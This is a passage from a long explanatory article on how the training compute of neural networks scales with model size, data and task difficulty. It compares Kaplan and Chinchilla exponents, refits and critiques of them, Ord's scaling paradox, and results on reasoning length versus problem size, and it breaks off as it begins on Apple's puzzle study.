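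In these runs, Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation accounts for only about 0.03 of the difference. Counting accounts for less than half of it. The apparent contradiction with Pearce and Song arises because the two groups start from different figures. Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 because they knew their batches were too large for small models. Porian and colleagues explain the drop from 0.88 to about 0.5, and Pearce and Song explain the drop from 0.73 to about 0.5. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also reproduced the gap in two-layer transformers by counting embeddings or leaving them out.

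### Refits and rival formulas

The exponent of 2 has held up well for text. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI partly reconstructed the original data and refitted the formula. Their values for α and β, 0.348 and 0.366, imply that cost grows as N^1.95, compared with N^2.19 in the original fit. With the new constants, the Chinchilla model's split between size and data is almost exactly optimal. The original constants implied that the model should have been smaller, although Hoffmann and colleagues had designed it to be optimal.

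Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla study differ by up to 15% from those implied by the model shapes printed beside them. Correcting the counts barely changed the study's well-known rule of thumb, and the best amount of text stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter across compute budgets. Liu and Gore find in the same data that the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C^0.51, but their best ratio is 36 tokens per parameter, so the exponent is more certain than the ratio.

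Estimates of the constant differ partly because the loss changes little near the optimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the most widely used way of finding the best split, which is to train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point. The two sides of the real curve differ in steepness unless α equals β, so the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place. For Llama 3 405B, the method overestimates the best amount of text by about 60%, but a model trained at that split would waste only 6.5% of its compute. Meta used the same method to get its published rule for Llama 3, D ∝ C^0.537, by which training compute would grow as N^2.16. The loss formula that Czech and colleagues use for Llama 3 has nearly equal exponents and implies about N^2.03.

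Other kinds of data give other exponents, because the exponent is about 2 only when α and β are similar, as they happen to be for ordinary text. Based on the ratios of β to α that Czech and colleagues list, cost would grow as N^1.64 for SODA, a model of mixed speech and text, and as N^1.52 for a mixture-of-experts model trained on several kinds of data at once.

The formula itself has critics. It treats the effects of size and text as independent, so that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against 404 published training runs and 134 of their own, and found that increasing both together helps more than the sum predicts. They propose

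L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

where k = 1 gives back the Chinchilla formula. On the published runs, this cuts the average error for larger models than those used in the fit from 1.5% to 0.5%. For runs with both much larger models and much more text, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% in their own data, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in the published data.

The extra exponent doesn't change the derivation, because whatever minimises the sum in brackets also minimises a power of it. Training compute still grows as N^(1+α/β). But the fitted values of α and β change, and small changes add up over a long extrapolation. At the compute of the largest current models, the optimal number of tokens per parameter differs between the two formulas by a factor of 100, so the optimal model size differs by a factor of ten. Measured optima followed the new formula more closely. The exponent of 2 is well supported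 over the range in which researchers have trained many models, but much less certain beyond it.

The coupled formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 is no better as it stands. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits both it and the Chinchilla formula to models that all had the same number of tokens per parameter. For models with other ratios, the 2020 formula explained 50% of the variation in loss on average, and the Chinchilla formula explained 78%. Barkeshli and colleagues would drop such formulas altogether. They argue that the Chinchilla formula has little theoretical support, and they predicted loss more accurately by training a small neural network to estimate it from N and D.

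Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point to a different weakness in the Chinchilla formula. It assumes that every training token is new, so it can't describe what happens when data run out and a model sees the same examples many times. Their version counts examples seen and unique examples separately, and adds a term for overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning general patterns. This term grows with N, so for any fixed stock of data there is a size beyond which a larger network does worse, however much compute it gets. With 60,000 images of handwritten digits, that size was about 250,000 parameters. Past such a point, developers need more data as well as more compute to benefit from a larger network.

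### A network with spikes

All these studies used units that pass on ordinary decimal numbers. Neurons mostly communicate in spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing pulses. Spiking neural networks imitate this. Each unit adds up its input over time, gradually loses part of the sum, and sends a pulse when the sum passes a threshold. Such networks could use much less energy on special chips that compute only when a pulse arrives.

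Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, measured how the best size of a spiking language model grows with compute. They trained models with 58 million to 1 billion parameters at four compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and located the best size at each budget with the parabola method. A pulse has no slope, since a tiny change in the input usually changes nothing, so the training program used a smooth curve in its place when it calculated adjustments. As in the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies, the exponent depends on which parameters count:

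| Parameters counted | N grows as C to the power | Implied exponent of cost in N |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.556 | 1.80 |
| All except the input embedding | 0.624 | 1.60 |
| Neither the input embedding nor the output layer | 0.748 | 1.34 |

The same spiking models and data give exponents that span nearly the whole distance between the Chinchilla and Kaplan results, depending on whether the vocabulary tables are counted. These tables make up between 15% and 67% of the models' parameters. When all parameters are counted, the exponent is close to that of ordinary models, and Saunders and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference from 0.5 to counting as well.

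For comparison, they also trained two kinds of model without spikes, a standard transformer and an RWKV model. RWKV models carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. This one has the same design as the spiking models but passes on ordinary numbers. The RWKV design added about 0.16 nats of loss at every budget. Spiking added 0.338 nats at the smallest budget, then 0.305, 0.266 and finally 0.225 at the largest. The penalty for spiking shrinks by about 0.075 nats for each tenfold increase in compute.

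Nobody knows whether the decline continues. Even the largest budget was tens of thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla's, and the comparison models had only one run per setting. The exponent is also uncertain, since it is 0.454 when fitted to two budgets, 0.537 with three and 0.556 with four. One further run, at ten times the largest budget, did come within 0.03 nats of the predicted loss. The study suggests that spikes by themselves don't give a network a very different training exponent. We can't conclude much about brains from it, because these models learned from text by the standard method and differ from other language models mainly in how their units signal.

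### Why developers depart from the optimum

The best split minimises the loss for a given training compute, but a model also costs 2N FLOP for every token it handles afterwards. If it handles U tokens over its lifetime, the total is about

6·N·D + 2·N·U.

Training a smaller model on more text can save compute overall if the model is used enough. With Epoch AI's constants in the loss formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would need 2.6 times as much text to reach the same loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, but processing each token would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute overall. By the same formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach Chinchilla's loss, no matter how much text it was trained on.

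Developers have trained some models on far more text than the rule of thumb suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts Llama 3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the rule of thumb. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, 1,200 times the optimum. The supply of useful text limits how much further developers can go.

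The largest model in a family is often trained on close to the compute-optimal amount of text. Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. The 8B model was trained on almost as much text. The 405B model has 51 times as many parameters and took only slightly more than 51 times the compute, so training compute within this family grows nearly linearly with N. The N² rule describes the compute needed to make the best use of a larger model, and developers who want a cheap small model don't follow it.

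The case for small models is stronger when a model produces several answers to each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes these repeated attempts in the budget. On eight tasks, the best model was much smaller than under the Chinchilla rule and was trained on far more text.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their training compute is 6 × active parameters × D. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) and Sarkar and colleagues both studied how sparse such a model should be for a given training compute. As the inactive share of parameters rises, the best total size increases and the best active size decreases, which leaves compute to train on more text. Hardware limits how sparse the model can usefully be. In one example from Sarkar and colleagues, with four servers for five days, the best design had a loss 0.031 nats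 lower than the sparsest one they considered, in which 98.5% of the parameters are inactive for any one token.

For these models, the exponent again depends on whether active or total parameters are counted. Between the two DeepSeek-V4 models, active parameters grow as the 0.77 power of total parameters. If that relationship holds and training text grows in proportion to active parameters, training cost grows as the square of active parameters but as the 1.54 power of total parameters.

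### Testing the estimate of N^1.6

The forum commenter's estimate that training compute grows as N^1.6 depends on equating two laws, one relating loss to parameter count N and the other relating loss to training compute C. That step is sound. In the Chinchilla formula, a model trained on unlimited text has a reducible loss proportional to N^(−α). When compute is split optimally between model size and amount of text, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Setting the two equal gives C ∝ N^(1+α/β), the same result as the full derivation. Kaplan and colleagues predicted their own optimum from a ratio of this kind.

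The commenter's estimate of 1.6 uses rounded exponents from 2020. The unrounded values, 0.076 and 0.050, give 1.52, and Kaplan and colleagues got 1.37 when they measured the best model sizes directly. Epoch AI's refit gives 1.95. The estimate is therefore too low for a dense language model trained at the best split between model size and data and counted in full, and too high for models that all get the same text.

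The commenter's other claim, that cost is polynomial in the number of neurons, holds under all of these rules. If width and depth grow together, the number of parameters N grows as M^1.5, where M is the number of units. Training cost then grows as M^1.5 if the amount of text stays the same, as M^2.05 under the 2020 rule and as M³ under the Chinchilla rule. Ten times as many units would therefore multiply the cost by about 32, 110 or 1,000. If only the width grows, the Chinchilla rule gives M⁴, which multiplies the cost by 10,000. The cost would be exponential only if the amount of text grew exponentially with the number of parameters, and no fit of these laws has it growing nearly that fast.

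## What a larger network gains in accuracy

Whether a larger model is worth training depends on how far the reducible loss falls. If this loss falls as x^(−b), where x is whatever the developer increases, halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as much x. That factor is 2 for b = 1, 8 for b = 1/3 and 64 for b = 1/6.

### The price of halving the reducible loss

Liu and Gore propose that current language models have exactly these three exponents. They split the loss into a floor and three reducible parts:

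L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ.

L₀ is the floor, D is the number of training tokens, m is the width and ℓ is the depth. The coefficients c_D, c_m and c_ℓ depend on the text and the details of the design, but according to this account the exponents don't.

A developer with a fixed number of parameters, N ≈ 12·m²·ℓ, has to trade width m against depth ℓ. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2·c_ℓ), so width and depth should grow in proportion, each as the cube root of N. Both terms then fall as N^(−1/3). Since N and D have the same exponent, each should grow as the square root of training compute C, and the reducible loss then falls as C^(−1/6).

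| What the developer increases | Its part of the loss falls as | Increase needed to halve that part |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1/m | 2 times |
| Depth | 1/ℓ | 2 times |
| Units, with width and depth in proportion | M^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Parameters, in the best shape | N^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Training text | D^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Training compute, at the best split | C^(−1/6) | 64 times |

At the best split, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. Doubling only the width halves that third, which removes a sixth of the reducible loss. To halve all of it, a developer has to double both width and depth, which multiplies the number of parameters by 8, and train on 8 times as much text.

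The compute required grows steeply as the reducible loss falls, but the growth is polynomial. Each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the compute by 64, so two halvings require 4,096 times the compute, and reducing the loss to a tenth of its original value requires a million times. If compute instead grew exponentially with the inverse of the reducible loss, and the first halving still multiplied it by 64, the second would multiply it by another 4,096.

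The evidence for these exponents is good but incomplete. Liu and Gore fitted the formula to the Chinchilla runs and to Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four of the Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pythia models vary too little in shape to show much about width and depth, and Liu and Gore call fixed exponents a hypothesis. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and found that the exponent for text varied from about 0.3 to 0.6.

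Other estimates of the compute exponent considerably change the compute needed per halving. The original Chinchilla fit gives 0.154, or about 90 times the compute. The refit by Barkeshli and colleagues gives 0.178, or about 49 times. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 in small transformers of up to 29 million parameters, which would mean about 1,700 times. They used different text from the Chinchilla study, split it into tokens differently, and had to assume a value for the floor.

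### Why loss follows a power law

Most explanations start from the data. In the quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most useful. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A network with room for n skills lacks all the later ones, whose frequencies add up to an amount proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the reducible loss falls as N^(−a). In this model, the loss follows a power law because the frequencies of skills in the text do.

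The same reasoning predicts how the loss falls with the amount of training text, D. If a skill must appear in the text some minimum number of times for a network to learn it, the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The exponent for text, a/(1+a), should therefore be smaller than the exponent for parameters, a. In Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data, the exponent for text is slightly larger, so at least this simple version of the reasoning needs amending.

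Liu and Gore derive their exponents from the way transformers work, without assuming a power law in the data:

- **Width.** A model stores each concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions. It knows far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and the concepts interfere with each other, which researchers call superposition. The squared overlap of two random directions is about 1/m on average, and the resulting error shrinks at the same rate.
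- **Depth.** Most layers make small, similar corrections to the same running result. Their errors partly cancel, as in an average of many measurements, and this leaves an error proportional to 1/ℓ. If the layers instead traced out successive steps of one smooth process, the error would fall as 1/ℓ³, but measurements on real models fit the averaging picture better.
- **Training time.** A function called softmax turns the model's final scores into probabilities. When the next token is nearly certain, the model has to push one probability close to 1, and the closer it gets, the weaker the error signal becomes. Progress slows to the −1/3 power of training time, which counts training steps weighted by their learning rate. In a single pass through the text, every step uses new tokens, so the same exponent appears for D.

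If the last point is right, developers who run out of new text could still lower the loss by training for more steps on the text they have, provided it is good and varied enough.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data does not. They built a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from point to point, choosing each link with equal probability. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The frequencies of the points and links did not follow a power law, but the loss still did as model size or the amount of data changed. A power-law curve fitted the loss with about a seventh of the squared error of an exponential curve when model size varied, and about a twenty-fourth when the amount of data varied.

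They then made the data more like language in three stages. They first generated sequences from the frequencies of token pairs in web text, then generated text with small transformers, and finally used the web text itself.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the network of points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Sequences based on pairs of tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
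| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the experiments, the loss could follow a power law even when the data didn't, which the quantization model can't explain. The exponents depended on both the data and the training method. Using a smaller random network, with 1,000 points, was enough to lower the exponent for parameters from 1.03 to 0.67. With a more common way of setting the initial weights and a few other changes to the training, the exponent for web text was 0.35.

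This counts against fixed exponents in general, but less against the narrower proposal for language models. The softmax argument applies only where a model's predictions must become nearly certain, and in the random network they never have to, because each point has about 13 neighbours that are all equally likely to come next. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may hold at different stages of training. Theories based on the statistics of language predict an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for data, which fits early training, while later training is closer to 1/3. Barkeshli and colleagues raise the more awkward possibility that the power law in model size might disappear if researchers could find the ideal training method for each size.

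### An early forecast for image recognition

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), published before the Chinchilla study, argues on theoretical grounds that training compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance, defined as the inverse of the error. The best networks of the time had more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to the number of examples, n. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as n². In statistical theory, the error falls at best as 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times the examples and therefore at least 16 times the compute.

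The measured exponent was much higher. "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" drew on 1,058 papers covering five kinds of task. For image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, it compared the error with the computation in one pass through each network. Compute grew as the 9th power of performance (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error takes 512 times the compute. When compute was measured by the total capacity of the training hardware instead, the exponent was about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for answering questions about a text, and around 50 for detecting objects, recognising names and translating.

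They used the hardware figures to project how much computation and money further progress would take. The lowest error on ImageNet at the time was 11.5%, reached with about 10²³ FLOP. An error of 5% would take 10²⁸ FLOP and about $100 billion, and an error of 1% would take 10³⁷ FLOP. An exponential curve fitted the data almost as well and gave 10³⁶ FLOP for the 5% target. The gap between the two projections shows that the data did little to determine the shape of the curve outside the measured range.

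Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay these prices, and concluded that progress would need much more efficient methods. IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* repeated the warning for a wider audience in 2021. Progress on ImageNet did slow. A later version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* names Google's 2022 model CoCa as the best classifier, with an error of about 9%. Nobody has tested the 5% projection directly, since even the largest training runs of 2025 used just over 10²⁶ FLOP, far short of the projected 10²⁸.

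The broader warning that costs would soon halt progress was less accurate. Those 2025 training runs used about a thousand times as much compute as the 2020 image classifier, and developers paid for them because language models had become so useful. The exponents are probably also too high. The fitted curve assumes that error can fall to zero, although some photographs are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Near the lowest achievable error, any further improvement takes far more compute, which inflates the fitted exponents.

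### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument about language models in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by Forethought. In the study by Kaplan and colleagues, the loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of compute. Ord defines accuracy as the inverse of the loss, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. The data needed grows as the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as the 13th.

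Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the compute it requires grows polynomially and intractable if it grows exponentially. Ord points out that this convention works partly because the powers that come up in practice are rarely above 3. Growth as the 20th power is polynomial, but a problem that requires it is hardly tractable. AI has still improved quickly, which Ord attributes to developers having a great deal of room to spend more. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

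The power of 20 comes from assuming that all of the loss can be removed. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible part, or floor, nearly halves the fitted exponent for model size in the Pythia models, and they expected the same problem in other early fits. Their refit of the Chinchilla formula puts the floor at 1.82 nats and the Chinchilla model's total loss at about 1.97, so no amount of compute could halve the total. About 49 times the compute would halve the reducible part, from 0.16 to 0.08, which would lower the total by only 4%.

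The power is therefore about 6 rather than 20 when only reducible loss is counted. The 70-fold increases in compute to GPT-3 and GPT-4 would each have been about enough to halve the reducible loss if OpenAI had split the compute in the best way. The Chinchilla curve flattens more than a power law would. Ord reads this as even worse scaling, but a floor on the loss produces the same flattening without changing how fast the reducible part falls.

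Ord's main point still holds after the correction, because even with a power of 6, each step forward takes a large multiple of the previous compute. Whether the step is worth it depends on how much a lower loss improves a model's abilities, and Ord agrees that the practical benefits may grow much faster than these measures of quality.

### From loss to ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. The weak claim is that loss falls as a power of compute, which measurements could refute. The strong claim is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that nobody can refute the strong claim as it stands, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when.

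Some sudden jumps in ability also come from the way researchers score a test. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with the same probability. If that probability rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 11% to 35% and then to 90%. A test that accepts only perfect answers shows a leap, while a count of wrong digits shows steady improvement. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite experiments in which apparent leaps in GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when researchers changed the scoring in this way.

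The same compounding is behind a reply to pessimism about scaling by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

If errors are independent, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake at 99% accuracy per step, 138 steps at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. The last two models score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one can do tasks five times as long.

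To test whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words, each with a number attached. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no knowledge or planning. All the models except the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first turn. The larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size, though no model family had more than four sizes. But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had a wrong total more than half the time within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models became more likely to make mistakes when their input included their own earlier ones. Larger models were no better in this respect, but models trained to reason before answering were.

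The formula only partly answers Ord. It makes task length inversely proportional to the error per step, so halving the error doubles the length. If the error per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, doubling the length would still take 64 times the compute. Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of software tasks leading models could complete doubled every seven months. That pace would take a 1,200-fold increase in compute each year, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms. Ord puts the actual yearly growth in compute and algorithms together at about 12-fold. Compounding alone therefore can't explain the trend. Errors on these tasks must have fallen much faster than the reducible loss, and training models to reason is one likely cause. In the adding task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four steps in a single turn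 when it had to answer at once, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100.

### Logarithms and power laws

Ord also describes a chart of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in which accuracy on mathematics problems rises in a straight line as compute is multiplied. Each further gain of the same size takes another multiplication of compute, so the cost appears to grow exponentially with ability. This seems to contradict a power law, but the same results can show both. If the error is ε = k·C^(−b), then taking logarithms gives

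−log ε = b·log C − log k.

The error falls as a power of compute, so the negative logarithm of the error rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The table shows this for an invented model with a starting error of 20% and an exponent of 1/6.

| Compute | Error | Accuracy | Times the error has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 13.6% | 86.4% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 9.3% | 90.7% | 1.11 |
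| 1,000 | 6.3% | 93.7% | 1.66 |

The compute needed to raise ability can be accurately described as growing exponentially or polynomially, depending on how ability is measured. Ability as measured in the last column rises with the logarithm of compute, so each further point takes exponentially more compute. The growth is polynomial if ability is measured by the inverse of the error instead. Accuracy in percent makes the returns look worse than either of these measures does, because the gains shrink from 6.4 points to 4.3 and then to 3.0. Over a short stretch in the middle of a test's range, accuracy can also look like a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as it does for o1.

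The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score on a logarithmic scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. On such scales, each additional point is usually assumed to multiply a model's odds of success by a fixed factor. Once a model gets most questions right, a fixed number of additional points therefore halves its error rate.

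According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Compute has grown exponentially over the same period, so the score has risen roughly with its logarithm. A point is not a fixed amount of usefulness, so this doesn't mean progress is slow. The same progress can be a steady yearly gain on one scale and a steady yearly doubling on another. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths, which turns an exponential rise into a nearly straight line.

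### Better algorithms and more compute

A trend over time doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because developers also improve their methods. Models that don't reason before answering have gained only 6 points a year on the index, less than half the rate of the leading models. The difference comes from new training methods, more computation per answer, and larger training runs. Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate how fast algorithms became more efficient, and got a somewhat higher rate than earlier studies.

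Ord accepts an estimate that each year training compute grew fourfold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. On this view, better algorithms lower only the constant in front of the power law and leave the exponent unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is true of most improvements but not of the most important one, the transformer. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of 2017's large models, the gap would have been about 77 times. Because the gap widens with scale, the transformer improved the exponent. The later changes to transformers that they tested together, such as new activation functions and ways of marking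 word order, left the exponent almost unchanged.

This also complicates a reply to Ord on LessWrong. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would continue even if developers stopped increasing their share of the economy's spending. Each year, better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 3 and better hardware by 1.4, for a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. With an exponent of 1/6, the reducible loss would halve about every three years. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla split, which both help more at larger scales. If future improvements also depend on scale, algorithms would advance more slowly once compute grew more slowly. With hardware gains alone, halving the reducible loss would take about twelve years. These figures are uncertain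 because they are extrapolated from small models to budgets many thousands of times larger.

In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expects greater compute to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, with a noticeable slowdown starting in 2027. New ways of using compute could delay this, as training for reasoning did when the gains from larger models began to flatten. Ord also doubts that revenue follows directly from compute. OpenAI has published graphs in which both tripled each year, but Ord thinks that revenue more likely determined how much compute the company could afford.

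## How cost grows with the difficulty of the task

A task can be harder because the problem is larger, because it takes more steps or because there is more to learn. These grow at different rates in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The size of the problem is n, but the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of steps. The amount to learn doesn't grow, because one short rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

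### Learning the task

In theory, training can be extremely hard even for a tiny network. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network of three units, each of which outputs +1 if its weighted sum passes a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. Two units read the same n inputs, each 0 or 1, and the third reads their outputs. The network has only 2n + 5 parameters, but it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of them gives the correct output for every example in a given list.

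Blum and Rivest proved that this question is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to such problems are quick to check, but with every known method, the worst-case time to find a solution grows faster than any power of n. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would lead to one for all of them, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a list of training examples. Set splitting is the problem of deciding whether n items can be divided into two groups so that none of several given collections falls entirely into one group. The network gets one input per item. Each item becomes an example with the correct output −1, and each collection becomes an example with the correct output +1. Every item must then be rejected by at least one of the first two units. If one unit rejected every member of a collection,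 it would also reject the collection, which the network has to accept. The items that each unit rejects therefore form the two groups, so finding the parameters also splits the set. A few extra examples rule out other ways for the third unit to combine its inputs.

This is consistent with the rule that training takes about 6ND FLOP. The theorem is about methods that always find a perfect setting of the parameters if there is one. Ordinary training makes a fixed number of small adjustments and keeps whatever parameters it ends up with, so a hard problem leads to a higher loss rather than a longer run. The examples in the proof also encode set-splitting problems, which are probably rare in ordinary text.

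Training is still hard in the worst case even if the network is allowed some mistakes. Blum and Rivest cite an earlier proof by Stephen Judd that the problem stays NP-complete for some networks even if they need to get only two-thirds of the examples right. Abrahamsen et al. showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that getting the total error below a given threshold is probably even harder than the NP-complete problems. But training can be much faster if the network is larger. For a version of the three-unit network with a different output unit, Blum and Rivest found that a single unit can learn anything the three units can, in polynomial time, if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. It needs about n²/2 inputs instead of n, which is a small increase compared with the exponential growth it avoids.

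No one has measured how training compute grows with the amount of structure in ordinary data, mainly because there is no agreed unit of structure. In the quantization model, the number of parameters grows linearly with the number of skills, so the compute needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square of the number of skills. But nobody has a reliable way to count the skills in a body of text.

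Board games offer a better yardstick, because the strength of the opponent sets the difficulty. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, summarises two studies by Neumann and Gros of networks that learn such games by playing against themselves, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero does. For two fully trained players A and B that differ only in size,

P_A/(P_A + P_B) ≈ N_A/(N_A + N_B),

where P is playing strength and N is the number of parameters. If the left side is A's expected share of the points, as in the Elo rating system used in chess, a network with twice the parameters of its opponent gets two-thirds of the points and one with ten times the parameters gets 91%. The number of parameters therefore grows linearly with strength, measured as the odds of winning. On the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 400 points, so parameters grow exponentially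 with the rating. Gros also takes training compute to grow as N², in which case 400 more points would require a hundred times the compute. The relation can't hold indefinitely, since no network can do better than perfect play.

### Reasoning length and the size of the problem

A network's size is fixed after training, and a model handles larger problems mainly by generating more text. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, apart from attention to earlier text, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of the total computation.

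In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) measured how the length of a model's reasoning grows with the size of a problem. They used Tents, a logic puzzle about placing tents next to trees on a grid, which an ordinary program can solve in time proportional to the number of cells. In the puzzles that DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved, the number of tokens they used also grew roughly linearly with the number of cells. None of the four models tested solved a grid with more than 100 cells. The reasoning of o3-mini was longest at about that size and got shorter on larger grids, which didn't happen with the other models.

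Some problems require at least linear growth. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, assume that only a limited amount of information about the earlier text can influence each new token. They then consider three problems:

- deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has more ones than zeros
- deciding whether a list contains two numbers that, added to the last one, make a multiple of a given number
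- deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links

For each, they prove that the length of the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. If the reasoning were shorter, they could construct two inputs that have different correct answers but that the model processes identically at every step, so the model would give the same answer to both.

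They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on inputs of size 5 to 101, with 500 examples of each size. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew about linearly with input size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens at the largest size on two of the problems. Much of that was probably unnecessary, since GPT-5.2 could do the second and third problems at size 101 almost perfectly when told to reason in 200 words. With limits of 50 or 100 words, its accuracy fell as the inputs grew.

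Most computer scientists think no method can solve NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, in polynomial time. If they are right, Tomlinson and colleagues point out, the number of reasoning tokens a transformer needs for these problems must grow faster than any power of the problem's size. The computation for each token grows only polynomially with the length of the text, so a polynomial number of tokens would make the total polynomial too. This limit applies to exact solutions in the worst case. Many practical instances are easier, and a nearly optimal answer is often good enough.

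### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In the best-known experiment with puzzles of increasing size, Apple researchers gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens each.

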